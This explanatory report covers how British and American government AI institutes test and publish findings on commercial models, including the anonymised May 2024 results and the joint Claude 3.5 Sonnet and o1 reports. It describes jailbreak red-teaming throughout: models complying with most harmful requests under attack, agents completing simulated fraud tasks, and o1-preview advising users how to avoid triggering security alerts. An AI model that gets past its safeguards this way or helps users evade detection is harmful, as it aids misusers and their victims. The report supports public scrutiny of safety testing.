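# How government AI institutes publish findings about named commercial models

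## What are government AI institutes, and on what terms do they test commercial models?

A government AI institute is a public body that tests the most capable AI models for dangers to national security and public safety. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build these models as commercial products, and an institute usually tests them with the company's agreement, often before the public can use them. The institute can then publish its findings with the model's name, publish them without the name, or share them only with officials and the company.

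The choice matters because outsiders have few other ways to check a company's claims about its own model. When the British government founded its institute, most tests of advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gives this as a reason for creating the institute.

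### The British and American institutes

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, launched the UK's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It grew out of an earlier government team, the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 14 February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute and kept the same abbreviation. It describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

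The AI Safety Institute (2024) called itself an independent evaluator in a paper on its testing methods. Its founding paper uses "independent" more narrowly, to mean that tests are free of commercial pressure. This does not imply independence from ministers, since the institute is part of a minister's department. Its leaders seem to have thought it needed more independence. In November 2024 the director, Oliver Ilott, and the chief technology officer, Jade Leung, welcomed a government plan to give the institute a basis in statute. They wrote in *Our First Year* that this would be a critical step towards the power and independence that the work required.

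The American counterpart has had three names. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025). It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 NIST (2025) told its staff and advisers that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was turning the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). That autumn CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

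CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. In November 2026, CAISSI had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in.

The American body also has duties that UK AISI does not list among its own. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as the industry's main point of contact in the US government. Its duties include assessing the AI systems of American companies and foreign adversaries, and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other countries. The same office tests American models and defends their makers' interests abroad. This is a reason to check which countries' models appear in its published reports, though it does not prove that the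 office tests American models leniently.

### Access without legal powers

Neither institute is a regulator, and neither can order a company to hand over an unreleased model or forbid a release. The British founding paper states that the institute will not decide government regulation and will not be responsible for a company's decision to release a model. Companies share information with the institute voluntarily. The 2024 paper on testing methods describes the institute's work as a "secondary check", which leaves the main responsibility for safety with the developer.

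Secretary Lutnick was blunter about the American body. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him saying of AI, at an awards ceremony in May 2025, "We're not going to regulate it." Access to unreleased models comes through agreements with individual developers. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*, US AISI announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. It is harder to determine what such agreements let a developer do to a report before publication.

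An executive order of 2 June 2026 kept testing voluntary. It told agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive them. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that the order creates no compulsory licence or clearance. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

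Voluntary access can stop at short notice, as it did for UK AISI in September 2026. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies to withhold the new models from UK AISI until American authorities had examined them, according to a Politico report summarised in Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior US official described it as existing policy for every new frontier model. According to Kelly, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to UK AISI.

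In October the administration withdrew the request, according to a Telegraph story cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The companies could again give UK AISI early access without going against the US government, but they had no duty to do so. The institute's early access therefore depends on developers' goodwill and, because it mostly tests American products, also depended on the US government's for at least those few weeks. It could lose that access if it publishes a result that embarrasses a developer.

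Once a model is on the market, an institute can test it without asking the developer. Ilott and Leung explained that UK AISI regularly does this to keep track of what the best public models can do. Such testing is easiest with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. CAISI has evaluated the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to NIST's news listing. It has also assessed GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026.

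Consent still buys a better test. In the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the testers set out what they want from a developer:

- a "helpful only" version of the model, which has not had the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, alongside the version that customers will use
- the ability to switch other protections on and off
- the ability to train the model further
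- regular technical discussions with the company's own testers, including sight of their results.

Developers frequently give American government testers models with reduced or absent safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Ordinary customers get little access of this kind. A test without the developer's cooperation may therefore underestimate what a closed model could do for someone who got past its protections.

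### What the testers look for

The tests mainly examine how capable the model is of helping with something harmful and how well its protections stop it from doing so.

Tests of dangerous capabilities check whether a model can help with chemical or biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, or carry out long tasks without human supervision. UK AISI has also studied effects on society, such as a model's ability to change people's beliefs. Its testers use several methods because each misses some things. Automated question sets are quick and cover many topics, but they do not resemble real use. In agent tests, the model receives software tools and a task with many steps, such as finding hidden text in a target computer system. Domain experts also probe the model by hand. In "human uplift" studies, testers compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such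 as web search. These studies are slow, but they come closest to measuring what matters most, which is whether the model makes a harmful act easier.

The date of a report matters partly because these results change quickly, and a result published a year after testing may describe a model that few people still use. Models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks 9% of the time in late 2023 and 50% of the time two years later, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025).

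Safeguards are the measures that make a model refuse or block harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt or procedure that gets the model to answer them anyway. Testers often report a compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers. A high rate shows that the safeguards failed, but not that the answers were correct or that a novice could have used them.

By December 2025, UK AISI's testers had found "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they had tested, though the effort required varied widely. The expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The institute did not name either model in its summary of that comparison, so readers cannot tell whose safeguards improved.

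Developers publish their own test results in a document called a system card, or model card, which usually comes out with the model. It is the natural place to look for a developer's safety claims, which an institute's findings might confirm or contradict.

### No certificates

"We never endorse the safety of a particular AI model," Ilott and Leung wrote. UK AISI has taken this position since its founding paper, and its testers say this is because the methods are too new to support a confident assurance that a system is safe. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but if it finds nothing, the ability may be absent, or the testers may have run out of time or missed the right way to bring it out.

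This is in slight tension with another purpose that UK AISI's testers give for independent evaluation, which is to verify what companies say about capabilities and safety. The two are compatible in principle, because an institute can find that a particular claim is false without ever declaring a model safe. But a developer cannot expect its model to be declared safe in return for access, while an unfavourable result remains possible. Lutnick's 2025 speech described something closer to reassurance, a place where companies could have someone check whether a model was safe.

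UK AISI also says that it cannot release all its results. In the 2024 paper, it promised a "select portion", with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It also keeps details of its methods confidential, because a developer who knew the tests could prepare a model to do well on them. Some of these limits are hard to dispute, since outsiders do not need the full text of a working jailbreak, or a biology test that shows which steps towards a weapon a model can explain. The reasons for secrecy apply much less obviously to a model's name or an overall conclusion.

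### Four decisions behind a published finding

Once the testers have a result, the institute must decide whether to publish it. Even if it doesn't, officials may use the result to prepare for a risk, and the developer may use it to fix a weakness before release. The developer may not get everything, though. UK AISI's testers have written that they were still working out how to disclose findings that bear on national security.

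The institute must then decide whether to name the model. An anonymised result can show how the technology is developing, but customers cannot tell from it which product has the problem. UK AISI routinely uses code names internally for each main AI company and each pre-release test, to protect commercial information. This practice is for security during the work and does not settle what the institute should publish afterwards.

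The institute then decides how to word the finding. It can present the same result as a compliance rate, as a comparison with an earlier model or as a general statement that safeguards need work. Before a model arrives, UK AISI staff write and approve a draft report that sets out the methods, the form of the results and the kinds of headline statement to expect. This should make it harder to change the criteria once the results are in, though staff can't settle the final wording until then.

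The last question is **when to publish**. In UK AISI's scheme, light automated testing takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. Manual testing adds another week or two, and the deepest investigations take several weeks. A developer may not leave that much time before launch. A report published before or with the model can inform a customer's first decision to use it, whereas a later report can also cover the safeguards that were actually released.

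### How much stays unpublished

UK AISI had evaluated 16 models by November 2024, when it published its first report on a named model, a joint study with US AISI of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had therefore tested commercial models for most of its first year without publishing a report that named one. By December 2025 the total had passed 30, and the institute wrote that it had so far shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. It presented that month's trends report as a way to share more with the public, though the report contained a selection of aggregated results.

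The American total is larger, but it counts evaluations, and one model can go through several. CAISI had completed more than 40 by 5 May 2026, including some of advanced models that their developers had still not released. A public report on an unreleased model would have revealed that the model existed as well as its weaknesses, so withholding the results is easier to defend. CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in mid-2026, even for models already on sale, which is harder to explain.

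## What did the UK publish in May 2024 without naming the models?

On 20 May 2024, the day before an AI summit opened in Seoul, UK AISI published test results for five unnamed commercial models that the public was already using. The results appeared in the institute's first technical blog post, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024). The post called the models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, and described them only as large language models released by "major labs".

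UK AISI ran the tests in April, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024), so it published the results within about seven weeks. The government announced them just before the summit, along with the institute's new San Francisco office. The government's press release, reprinted in SystemTek's *UK Government’s trailblazing Institute for AI Safety to open doors* (2024), called UK AISI the first government-backed organisation in the world to publish such results.

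That description is fair if "results" means measured rates. Three months earlier, in its paper on testing methods, the AI Safety Institute had described a demonstration in which users got past a model's safeguards immediately with basic techniques. The institute did not name that model either, and it warned that the demonstrations were not meant as robust research.

By this time, UK AISI had also tested at least one model before its release. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, mentioned the test in the progress report and promised to share more about such work in due course. The May post covers only models already on the market.

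### What the models could do

The capability results were mixed. In the cyber tests, models had to find hidden text in puzzles written for students. The most capable models solved more than half of 83 high-school-level puzzles but made little progress on 12 at university level. On more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions, most models did about as well as human experts, who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. UK AISI also gave some models software tools and tasks to carry out alone. Purple and Blue finished 20–40% of the tasks that would take a human expert less than an hour, and none of those that could take more than four hours.

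### How well the safeguards held

UK AISI reported safeguard results for Red, Purple, Green and Blue, but not for Yellow. It said in general terms that it had concentrated some of its work on the most capable models, which may be why Yellow is missing. But its headline finding was that "all tested LLMs" (large language models) remained highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, and the press release put this next to the figure of five models. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reported that the safeguards of all five were ineffective. The AI Security Institute itself later described its published results as covering four models.

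The testers used two sets of harmful questions. One came from HarmBench, a public collection that researchers use to compare safeguards. UK AISI wrote the other privately and limited it to harmful information that people are unlikely to need for any legitimate purpose. The testers first asked each model the questions plainly, then asked again with an attack designed to get past the model's refusals, using only the standard programming interface. They developed each attack on a small group of questions and measured it on different ones, so the results should not depend on tuning to particular questions.

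A language model made most of the judgements about compliance, and human experts also graded some answers. UK AISI measured compliance in two ways, using the tested model's first answer and using the most compliant of five answers to the same question.

Most of the models had fairly low compliance rates without an attack. Green was the exception, answering up to 28% of the private harmful questions. The institute had chosen those questions to have little innocent use, so leniency toward borderline requests is unlikely to explain the result.

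When attacked, all four models complied at least once in five attempts on almost every question in both sets. UK AISI showed these results in a chart without giving percentages in the text, and reporters took different figures from it. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* gave a range of 90–100% over five attempts, while Engadget's *UK's AI Safety Institute easily jailbreaks major LLMs* gave 98–100%. The AI news site Data Phoenix also reported single-attempt rates of 56% to 100% on the private questions. The chart covered two question sets and two ways of counting, which may explain some of the differences.

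Taking the best of five attempts raises the compliance rate a lot. If a model complies half the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that it refuses all five times is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so it would count as compliant on about 97% of questions. On this measure, it would look almost as weak as a model that always complies. The measure is still realistic, because a malicious user can ask again.

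A compliant answer can still be wrong, so the testers also measured correctness. They had no answer key they could report against for the harmful questions, so they asked harmless questions on similar subjects, with and without the attack, and compared the models' accuracy. Accuracy did not fall substantially under the attack. UK AISI concluded that the models "may" give correct information when they comply. This evidence is indirect, since a model could be right about the harmless question and wrong about the harmful one.

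### What a reader could work out

Each colour referred to the same model throughout the post, so a reader could put together a rough profile of each one.

| Model | Chemistry and biology | Tasks done alone | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Similar to experts | No result reported | Gave way to attack |
| Purple | Similar to experts, and better on some advanced biology | 20–40% of short tasks, no long ones | Gave way to attack |
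| Green | Slightly weaker than experts | Under 10% of short tasks | Gave way to attack; answered up to 28% of private harmful questions without one |
| Blue | Similar to experts | 20–40% of short tasks, no long ones | Gave way to attack |
| Yellow | More incomplete answers than experts | No result reported | No result reported |

The attack results cannot support a ranking of the models because UK AISI built a separate attack for each one. If Red complied less often than Blue under attack, Red might have had better safeguards, or the testers might have used a weaker attack on it. The AI Security Institute later listed a similar problem among its open questions, asking how much effort to spend drawing out each model's abilities when time is short and how this affects comparisons between systems.

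The results without an attack are easier to compare because every model received the same questions in the same plain form. Green probably refused less often than the other three, at least on the private set.

Some of the capability differences are less reliable. Yellow stood out in chemistry and biology because the automated grader marked many of its answers as only partly complete, and the automated grader and human graders disagreed most on this kind of judgement. Their agreement on partial answers scored 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Human graders scored 0.8 with one another.

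The published results do not identify any product. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that the models' names and versions were unknown. It also quoted Zoe Kleinman, the BBC's technology editor, who doubted that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-4o or Google's Project Astra. Her doubt about GPT-4o fits the dates, since OpenAI released it on 13 May, after the April tests, but that rules out only one candidate. Readers also could not tell how many developers were involved, because one company might have made two of the five models.

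The main finding, that all tested models were vulnerable, would have been a serious charge against every developer on a public list. Because the list was secret, any developer could suppose, or let its customers suppose, that its own model was not on it. Nor could anyone compare the finding with a particular company's safety claims. Without version numbers, outsiders also could not check later whether a developer had fixed the weakness.

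UK AISI wrote that it had shared detailed findings with each developer about that developer's own model, so that the company could assess and improve the model's safety. The maker of Green could therefore start work on the problem, but a business that had built a service on Green could not know it was affected.

UK AISI also softened the findings by stating in the May post that the work gave no assurance that a model was "safe" or "unsafe". This went further than its founding paper, which had ruled out declaring any system safe. The statement may seem slightly at odds with the phrase "highly vulnerable", but the two are consistent. The tests measured how the models responded to questions through a programming interface, and UK AISI wrote that it still planned to examine other layers of protection. The tests would not have shown, for example, whether a developer watches for suspicious accounts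 and closes them.

### How the press reported it

Reporters mentioned that the models were unnamed but focused on the jailbreaks. Engadget treated the findings as a mark against AI developers in general. TechRadar's *AI guardrails can be easily beaten, even if you don't mean to* contrasted them with the safety claims of "leading AI developers, such as OpenAI, Meta and Google", although readers could not tell whether those companies' models were among the five. Anonymity protected the developer of the weakest model, but it also cast suspicion on companies whose models UK AISI may not have tested. Infosecurity Magazine described the four models as among the most used chatbots, a detail not in UK AISI's post.

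Cybersecurity Dive called uncertainty about the safety measures built into vendors' products "troubling" for corporate buyers, particularly when many companies had not set up safeguards of their own. A security manager who read the results would have learned that at least one commercial model answered a substantial share of harmful questions without any attack. Without the models' names, the manager could add protections to every model the company used, but could not question Green's supplier or choose a different one.

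On 17 May, three days before UK AISI published the results, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, criticised UK AISI's lack of powers. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* covered both the results and the criticism. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that voluntary access limited which models UK AISI could test and also affected how evaluators designed their tests, because current practice suited companies better than the public or regulators. It wanted officials to have a legal power to approve models before they reached the market. That would address access, but officials would still have to decide which results to publish.

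### No stated reason for withholding the names

UK AISI gave no reason for the anonymity. Its only comment in the post is a note in brackets, "models are anonymised", and it did not explain the decision in the progress report or the press release. When the results came out, the institute declined to say publicly which models or companies it had tested, according to Computer Weekly. There appears to be no published reply to a freedom of information request about the names.

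The nearest thing to an official explanation is the institute's general policy of withholding proprietary, sensitive or national security information. Viscount Camrose, a minister in the department, repeated that policy in a written answer to Parliament on 9 May, eleven days before the post. He wrote that the institute would publish its findings "where it is appropriate to do so", in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A later ministerial answer, also on Parallel Parliament, cited the "headline results" of the exercise without naming the models.

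The government took a similar line in January 2026, when an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI early access to their latest models. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the minister, Kanishka Narayan, refused to give a "running commentary" on which models the institute was testing or could use, because of "commercial and security sensitivities". The question was about access before release, when naming a model can reveal a company's plans.

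These reasons fit the May 2024 results less well. The five models were already public and the safeguard tests used a standard interface, so naming the models would probably not have revealed a trade secret. The security argument is stronger for Green than for the other three models in those tests, because naming it would have shown malicious users which of the four was least likely to refuse a plain request. The other three had fairly low compliance rates until the testers used attacks that the institute did not publish.

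UK AISI could have given a scientific reason for not naming the models. It used a different attack for each model, so newspapers might have turned named results into a ranking that the method did not justify. UK AISI did not give this reason in May 2024, though it wrote something similar in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, saying that it did not intend to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers". A clear warning against ranking might have dealt with much of the problem.

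The institute may also have withheld the names because it relied on developers for early access to models. Computer Weekly cited a Politico report that three of the four major developers had already failed to provide the early access they had agreed to. In January 2025, Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, discussed this dependence in TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety*. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," he said, adding that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system. He was describing the institute's general position eight months after the post, so his remark makes this explanation more plausible but does not prove it.

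## What did the joint US–UK reports say about Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI o1?

On 19 November 2024, six months after the colour-coded results of May, UK AISI and US AISI published a joint report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the model's name on the cover. On 18 December they published a second report, on OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The technical reports run to 47 and 34 pages. NIST published a short web summary of each, and UK AISI posted the same summaries on its own site.

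MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) puts "joint" in quotation marks, with some justification. The American and British staff discussed methods and interpretation, but each institute ran its own tests and reported them under its own name, so readers can see which government is responsible for each result.

### How the two institutes tested

Both institutes had access to each model for a limited period before its release. According to the Sonnet report, staff first ran practice tasks and checked the results for faults in the set-up that might be holding the model back. They fixed those faults, ran the full tests and wrote up the findings, sharing initial findings with Anthropic before the release. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) followed much the same procedure for o1 and shared initial findings with OpenAI, but faults remained after the first full run, so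 they fixed those and ran all the tests again.

Most of the tests were agent tests, in which the model proposed an action, such as running a command, and the testers' software carried it out in an isolated environment. The model then received the result and proposed its next action, continuing until it finished the task or ran out of steps.

For the cyber tests, both institutes mainly reported Pass@10, which counts a task as solved if the model succeeds in any of ten attempts. This suits hacking puzzles because an attacker can usually tell right away whether an attempt has worked, and can try again if it hasn't. It also gives a higher figure than averaging over all attempts would. On the American cyber tests, o1 solved 45% of tasks within ten attempts, but only about 35% of its individual attempts succeeded.

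The institutes ran the same tests on models already on the market, which they called reference models, to learn how much a new model would add to what a malicious user could already get. The table gives the tested model's score first, then the best reference model's score.

| | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Report published | 19 November 2024 | 18 December 2024 |
| Model released | 22 October 2024 | 5 December 2024 |
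| Version tested | Pre-release version | Pre-release version without the full set of mitigations and with tool-calling faults |
| Reference models | Earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview, GPT-4o | Both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview, GPT-4o |
| US cyber tests (Cybench) | 32.5%, against 35% | 45%, against 35% |
| UK cyber tests, technical non-expert level | 90%, against 82% | 79%, against 90% |
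| UK cyber tests, apprentice level | 36%, against 29% | 46% or 36% (the report gives both), against 46% |
| US biology tests | Below human experts on three of five question sets | Below human experts on four of five question sets |
| UK biology tests | Findings withheld | Findings withheld |
| US AI development tests | 57%, against 48% | 48%, against 49% |
| UK software engineering tests | 66%, against 64% | 50%, against 67% |
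| UK general reasoning tests | 47%, against 35% | 57%, against 58% |
| Safeguards | Results from both institutes | No results |

The institutes did not run every test on every reference model. In the Sonnet report, for example, UK AISI compared the new model only with the earlier Sonnet and GPT-4o.

### What Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do

UK AISI's cyber suite had 47 tasks, 15 from a public competition and 32 that its staff and outside experts wrote. As in May, the model had to find hidden text in each task. Reviewers rated the tasks by the skill a person would need. A "technical non-expert" is someone like a software engineer with little knowledge of security, an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience, and a "practitioner" has three to ten.

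The upgraded Sonnet solved 90% of the 29 non-expert tasks and 36% of the 14 apprentice tasks, compared with 82% and 29% for the earlier Sonnet. The difference at apprentice level amounts to only one more task solved. Every model failed the three tasks at practitioner level or above.

British testers also helped the model by hand on some tasks it had failed, to see how much help it needed. On one hard task, it consistently found two of the three weaknesses in the target but could not exploit the one that mattered most, even with hints. On an easier task, it failed to write working code even after a tester gave it the right strategy and a partial program. These trials suggest that a beginner could not have got the model to complete such tasks with a few good suggestions, although the testers tried only a handful of tasks.

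US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 tasks from professional-level hacking competitions. Sonnet solved 32.5% of them and the best reference model solved 35%, a difference of one task. US AISI treated the two results as equal because the gap was smaller than the measurement error.

The biology results came from US AISI alone. It compared Sonnet's answers with those of PhD-level scientists on LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Sonnet did much worse than the scientists on planning cloning experiments, troubleshooting laboratory protocols and reading scientific figures. It did about as well as they did on reading tables, and slightly better on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it could use software for handling them.

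US AISI said that these questions cover ordinary research and do not test whether a model would help with something plainly dangerous, such as a biological weapon. UK AISI also tested the model's biological abilities but was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". So the report contains no result on the biological danger that the public would probably most want to know about.

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, drew a stronger conclusion in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, which found "significant shortcomings" in both biology and safeguards. The safeguard results support this, but the biology results mostly do not. The model trailed experts on three of the five question sets, and its one clear success was in working with sequences, a skill that medical researchers also want.

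In the software tests, US AISI asked the model to improve the quality or speed of other AI models. A score of 0% meant no improvement and 100% meant matching the best human result. Sonnet averaged 57%. The better of the two reference models, the earlier Sonnet, scored 48% according to the report's list of main findings but 46% according to its detailed results. Whichever figure is right, US AISI found no statistically significant improvement over the earlier Sonnet, though a reader who saw only the headline percentages would probably have assumed there was one.

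On UK AISI's own software tasks, the model scored 66%, against 64% for the best reference model. The gap was wider in general reasoning, at 47% against 35%. UK AISI admitted that staff had not run some of these tasks the intended number of times and may have recorded some technical breakdowns as failures by the model.

The capability results suggest that in October 2024 the upgraded Sonnet was somewhat better than its predecessor at several tasks and about as good at hacking as the best models already on sale. Its release probably gave attackers little that they didn't already have, at least in the areas that the institutes tested and reported.

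### How easily testers got past Sonnet's safeguards

The safeguard results were much less favorable to Anthropic. UK AISI used several sets of harmful requests, including part of HarmBench, a public collection it had also used in May, and a private set about criminal activity that it had written in consultation with the Home Office. It used existing attacks without adapting them to the upgraded Sonnet. The institutes withheld the details of the attacks, whereas in May UK AISI had withheld the names of the models.

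The main measure was again the compliance rate, with a language model judging the responses. As in May, UK AISI reported the rate for a single attempt and for the best of five.

| Requests | Upgraded Sonnet, one attempt | Upgraded Sonnet, within five attempts | Earlier Sonnet, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 77.8% | 97.8% | 98.7% |
| Criminal activity | 71.8% | 85.3% | 97.1% |

The table shows results for the strongest attack that UK AISI tried on these questions. The five-attempt figures are lower than chance alone would give. If every criminal-activity request had the same 71.8% chance of success each time, five independent attempts would have got an answer to more than 99% of them. The actual figure was 85.3%, so the model must have refused some requests consistently. Sonnet's safeguards still blocked some requests under attack, though only about one in 45 for HarmBench.

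UK AISI warned against reading the fall in the attack's success rate from 98.7% to 77.8% as an improvement in Anthropic's safeguards. It had tuned the attack on the earlier Sonnet, and an attack usually works best on the model it was designed for. An attacker who spent time on the new model might have restored the old rate. Two other attacks gave conflicting evidence. One succeeded more often on the new model than on the old one (60.7% against 35.7% within five attempts), and the other succeeded less often (19% against 53% within twenty).

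The judge's verdicts seem fairly reliable. For each combination of model, question set and attack, staff checked at least 80 of the answers the judge had marked as compliant, or all of them if there were few. They agreed with the judge more than 90% of the time for the strongest attack on the upgraded Sonnet and more than 95% of the time in the other cases.

UK AISI also repeated its May check on the quality of answers, this time with harmless graduate-level science questions. Accuracy was 60.6% without the attack and 60.1% with it, so the attack did not make the model noticeably less able.

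The other headline result came from AgentHarm, a test that UK AISI developed with the security company Gray Swan AI. It gives an AI agent malicious tasks, such as fraud or cybercrime, that require several tools. The tools are simulated, so no one is harmed. The harm score measures how much of each task the agent completes, so it falls when the model refuses and also when it tries but performs badly. A simple attack raised Sonnet's average harm score from 5.8% to 70.6% and the share of tasks it complied with from 12.9% to 84.4%.

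The harm score includes the quality of the work, so in that respect it is more informative than a compliance rate. But the imitation tools make the tasks easier than they would be in reality, as UK AISI noted, so a 70.6% score does not mean that the model could have completed 70.6% of real frauds.

To measure helpfulness, US AISI tried four attacks using HarmBench requests about cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons or drugs, and other illegal activities. A language model graded each answer from 1 to 5. A 1 meant the answer was no help, usually because the tested model had refused. A 3 meant an accurate outline with gaps, a 4 meant comprehensive and accurate detail on all the main points, and a 5 meant the answer could not be significantly improved.

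Without an attack, 98% of Sonnet's answers scored 1. Under each of the four attacks, at least half scored 4 or 5, and at least 14% scored 5. So the safeguards worked very well against plain requests but badly against jailbreaks that a user could look up. The institutes used three publicly known attacks with little or no change, and the fourth was UK AISI's private version of a public technique.

The American grades are somewhat uncertain. US AISI adjusted its grader until it agreed reasonably well with staff on 50 sample answers. The two gave the same grade to 32 answers and were within one point of each other on 47. The grader was slightly generous at the top of the scale, giving a 4 or 5 to 25 answers, while staff gave those grades to 21. Staff graded by intuition, without written criteria. These problems could move the "at least half" figure by several percentage points, but they could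 not plausibly reverse the finding that the safeguards failed.

US AISI's grader was itself a "helpful only" version of the upgraded Sonnet. This version would not refuse to read harmful material, and Anthropic has never released it. Outsiders therefore could not repeat the grading exactly, though they could try public jailbreaks on the Sonnet that customers used.

In the technical report, US AISI found that in every category it tested, variants of public jailbreaks led the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to comply with most harmful requests. UK AISI judged that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting answers to malicious questions. Both said their findings were consistent with earlier research on other AI systems. NIST's web summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, reports that US testers got past the safeguards in most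 cases and UK testers did so routinely. It gives percentages for the cyber and software tests, but the safeguard rates are only in the technical report.

This was far more useful than the May results to a company that used Sonnet. A security manager could learn that this particular product would probably answer harmful requests from a user who applied a known jailbreak, and could add other protections or question Anthropic. The safeguard tests did not show whether switching to an OpenAI model would help, because they compared Sonnet only with its earlier version, although the institutes used OpenAI's models for comparison elsewhere in the report.

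The results also do not show how much harm Sonnet was likely to cause, because the institutes, like UK AISI in May, did not test protections outside the AI system itself. They acknowledged that companies and countries disagree about which requests a model should refuse. To try to avoid that dispute, they used requests that models generally refuse unless the models have been jailbroken.

### What o1 could do

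The o1 report is shorter, partly because it has no section on safeguards. It covers cyber abilities, biology, and software and AI development. UK AISI again withheld its biology findings, using the same wording as before.

The institutes tested a version of o1 that differed from the one customers received. It lacked the full set of mitigations planned for release, and it made errors in calling tools and formatting its output, a serious handicap in tests where the model can act only through tools. Staff rewrote prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, but they warned that a version with better tool use might score higher on many tests. The report makes "no claims about the performance of other versions of o1". Elsewhere, however, it describes the model as a version of o1 released on 5 December, so a reader who skipped the page on limitations could easily have mistaken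 the scores for those of the finished product.

Before the results were public, OpenAI (2024) mentioned in its system card, published with the model on 5 December, that the two institutes had evaluated "a version of the o1 model". The card did not include their findings.

On Cybench, o1 solved 18 of the 40 tasks (45%), against 14 (35%) for the best reference models. It solved every task that any other model had solved, plus three cryptography tasks that none of them had. It solved one of those three in all ten attempts. The American testers also noticed that o1 kept solving tasks late in a long session, when the other models had mostly stopped making progress. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the model's work and gave opinions on its strengths and on how realistic the tasks were, but the report doesn't give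 their conclusions.

In the British cyber tests, o1 looked less impressive. It solved 79% of tasks at technical non-expert level, while the upgraded Sonnet solved 90%. UK AISI judged o1 to be within the margin of error of the best reference models on most of the skills it tested. The two institutes' results are compatible because o1's advantage on Cybench was mostly in cryptography, which would count for less in a different mix of tasks.

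The report is inconsistent about o1's score at apprentice level. Its list of main findings gives 46% for both o1 and the best reference model, but its detailed results give 36% for o1 and 46% for Sonnet. NIST's web summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, also gives 36% and 46%, so UK AISI more likely intended the lower figure. However, 36% doesn't fit the report's count of 13 tasks at this level, since solving five would be 38% and solving six would be 46%. Someone may have copied the 36% from o1's score for finding vulnerabilities at apprentice level, which is the same. With so few tasks, the choice between the figures makes little difference to any conclusion about risk, but it matters to anyone who wants to quote the report as showing that o1 matched Sonnet or fell behind it.

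In a short passage on network tasks, UK AISI wrote that o1-preview, which OpenAI was already selling, could warn users when a technique it had recommended might set off security alerts, and could advise them on how to avoid this. UK AISI expected o1 to be able to do the same. The passage gives no figure for how often o1-preview did this, and the web summary omits the finding.

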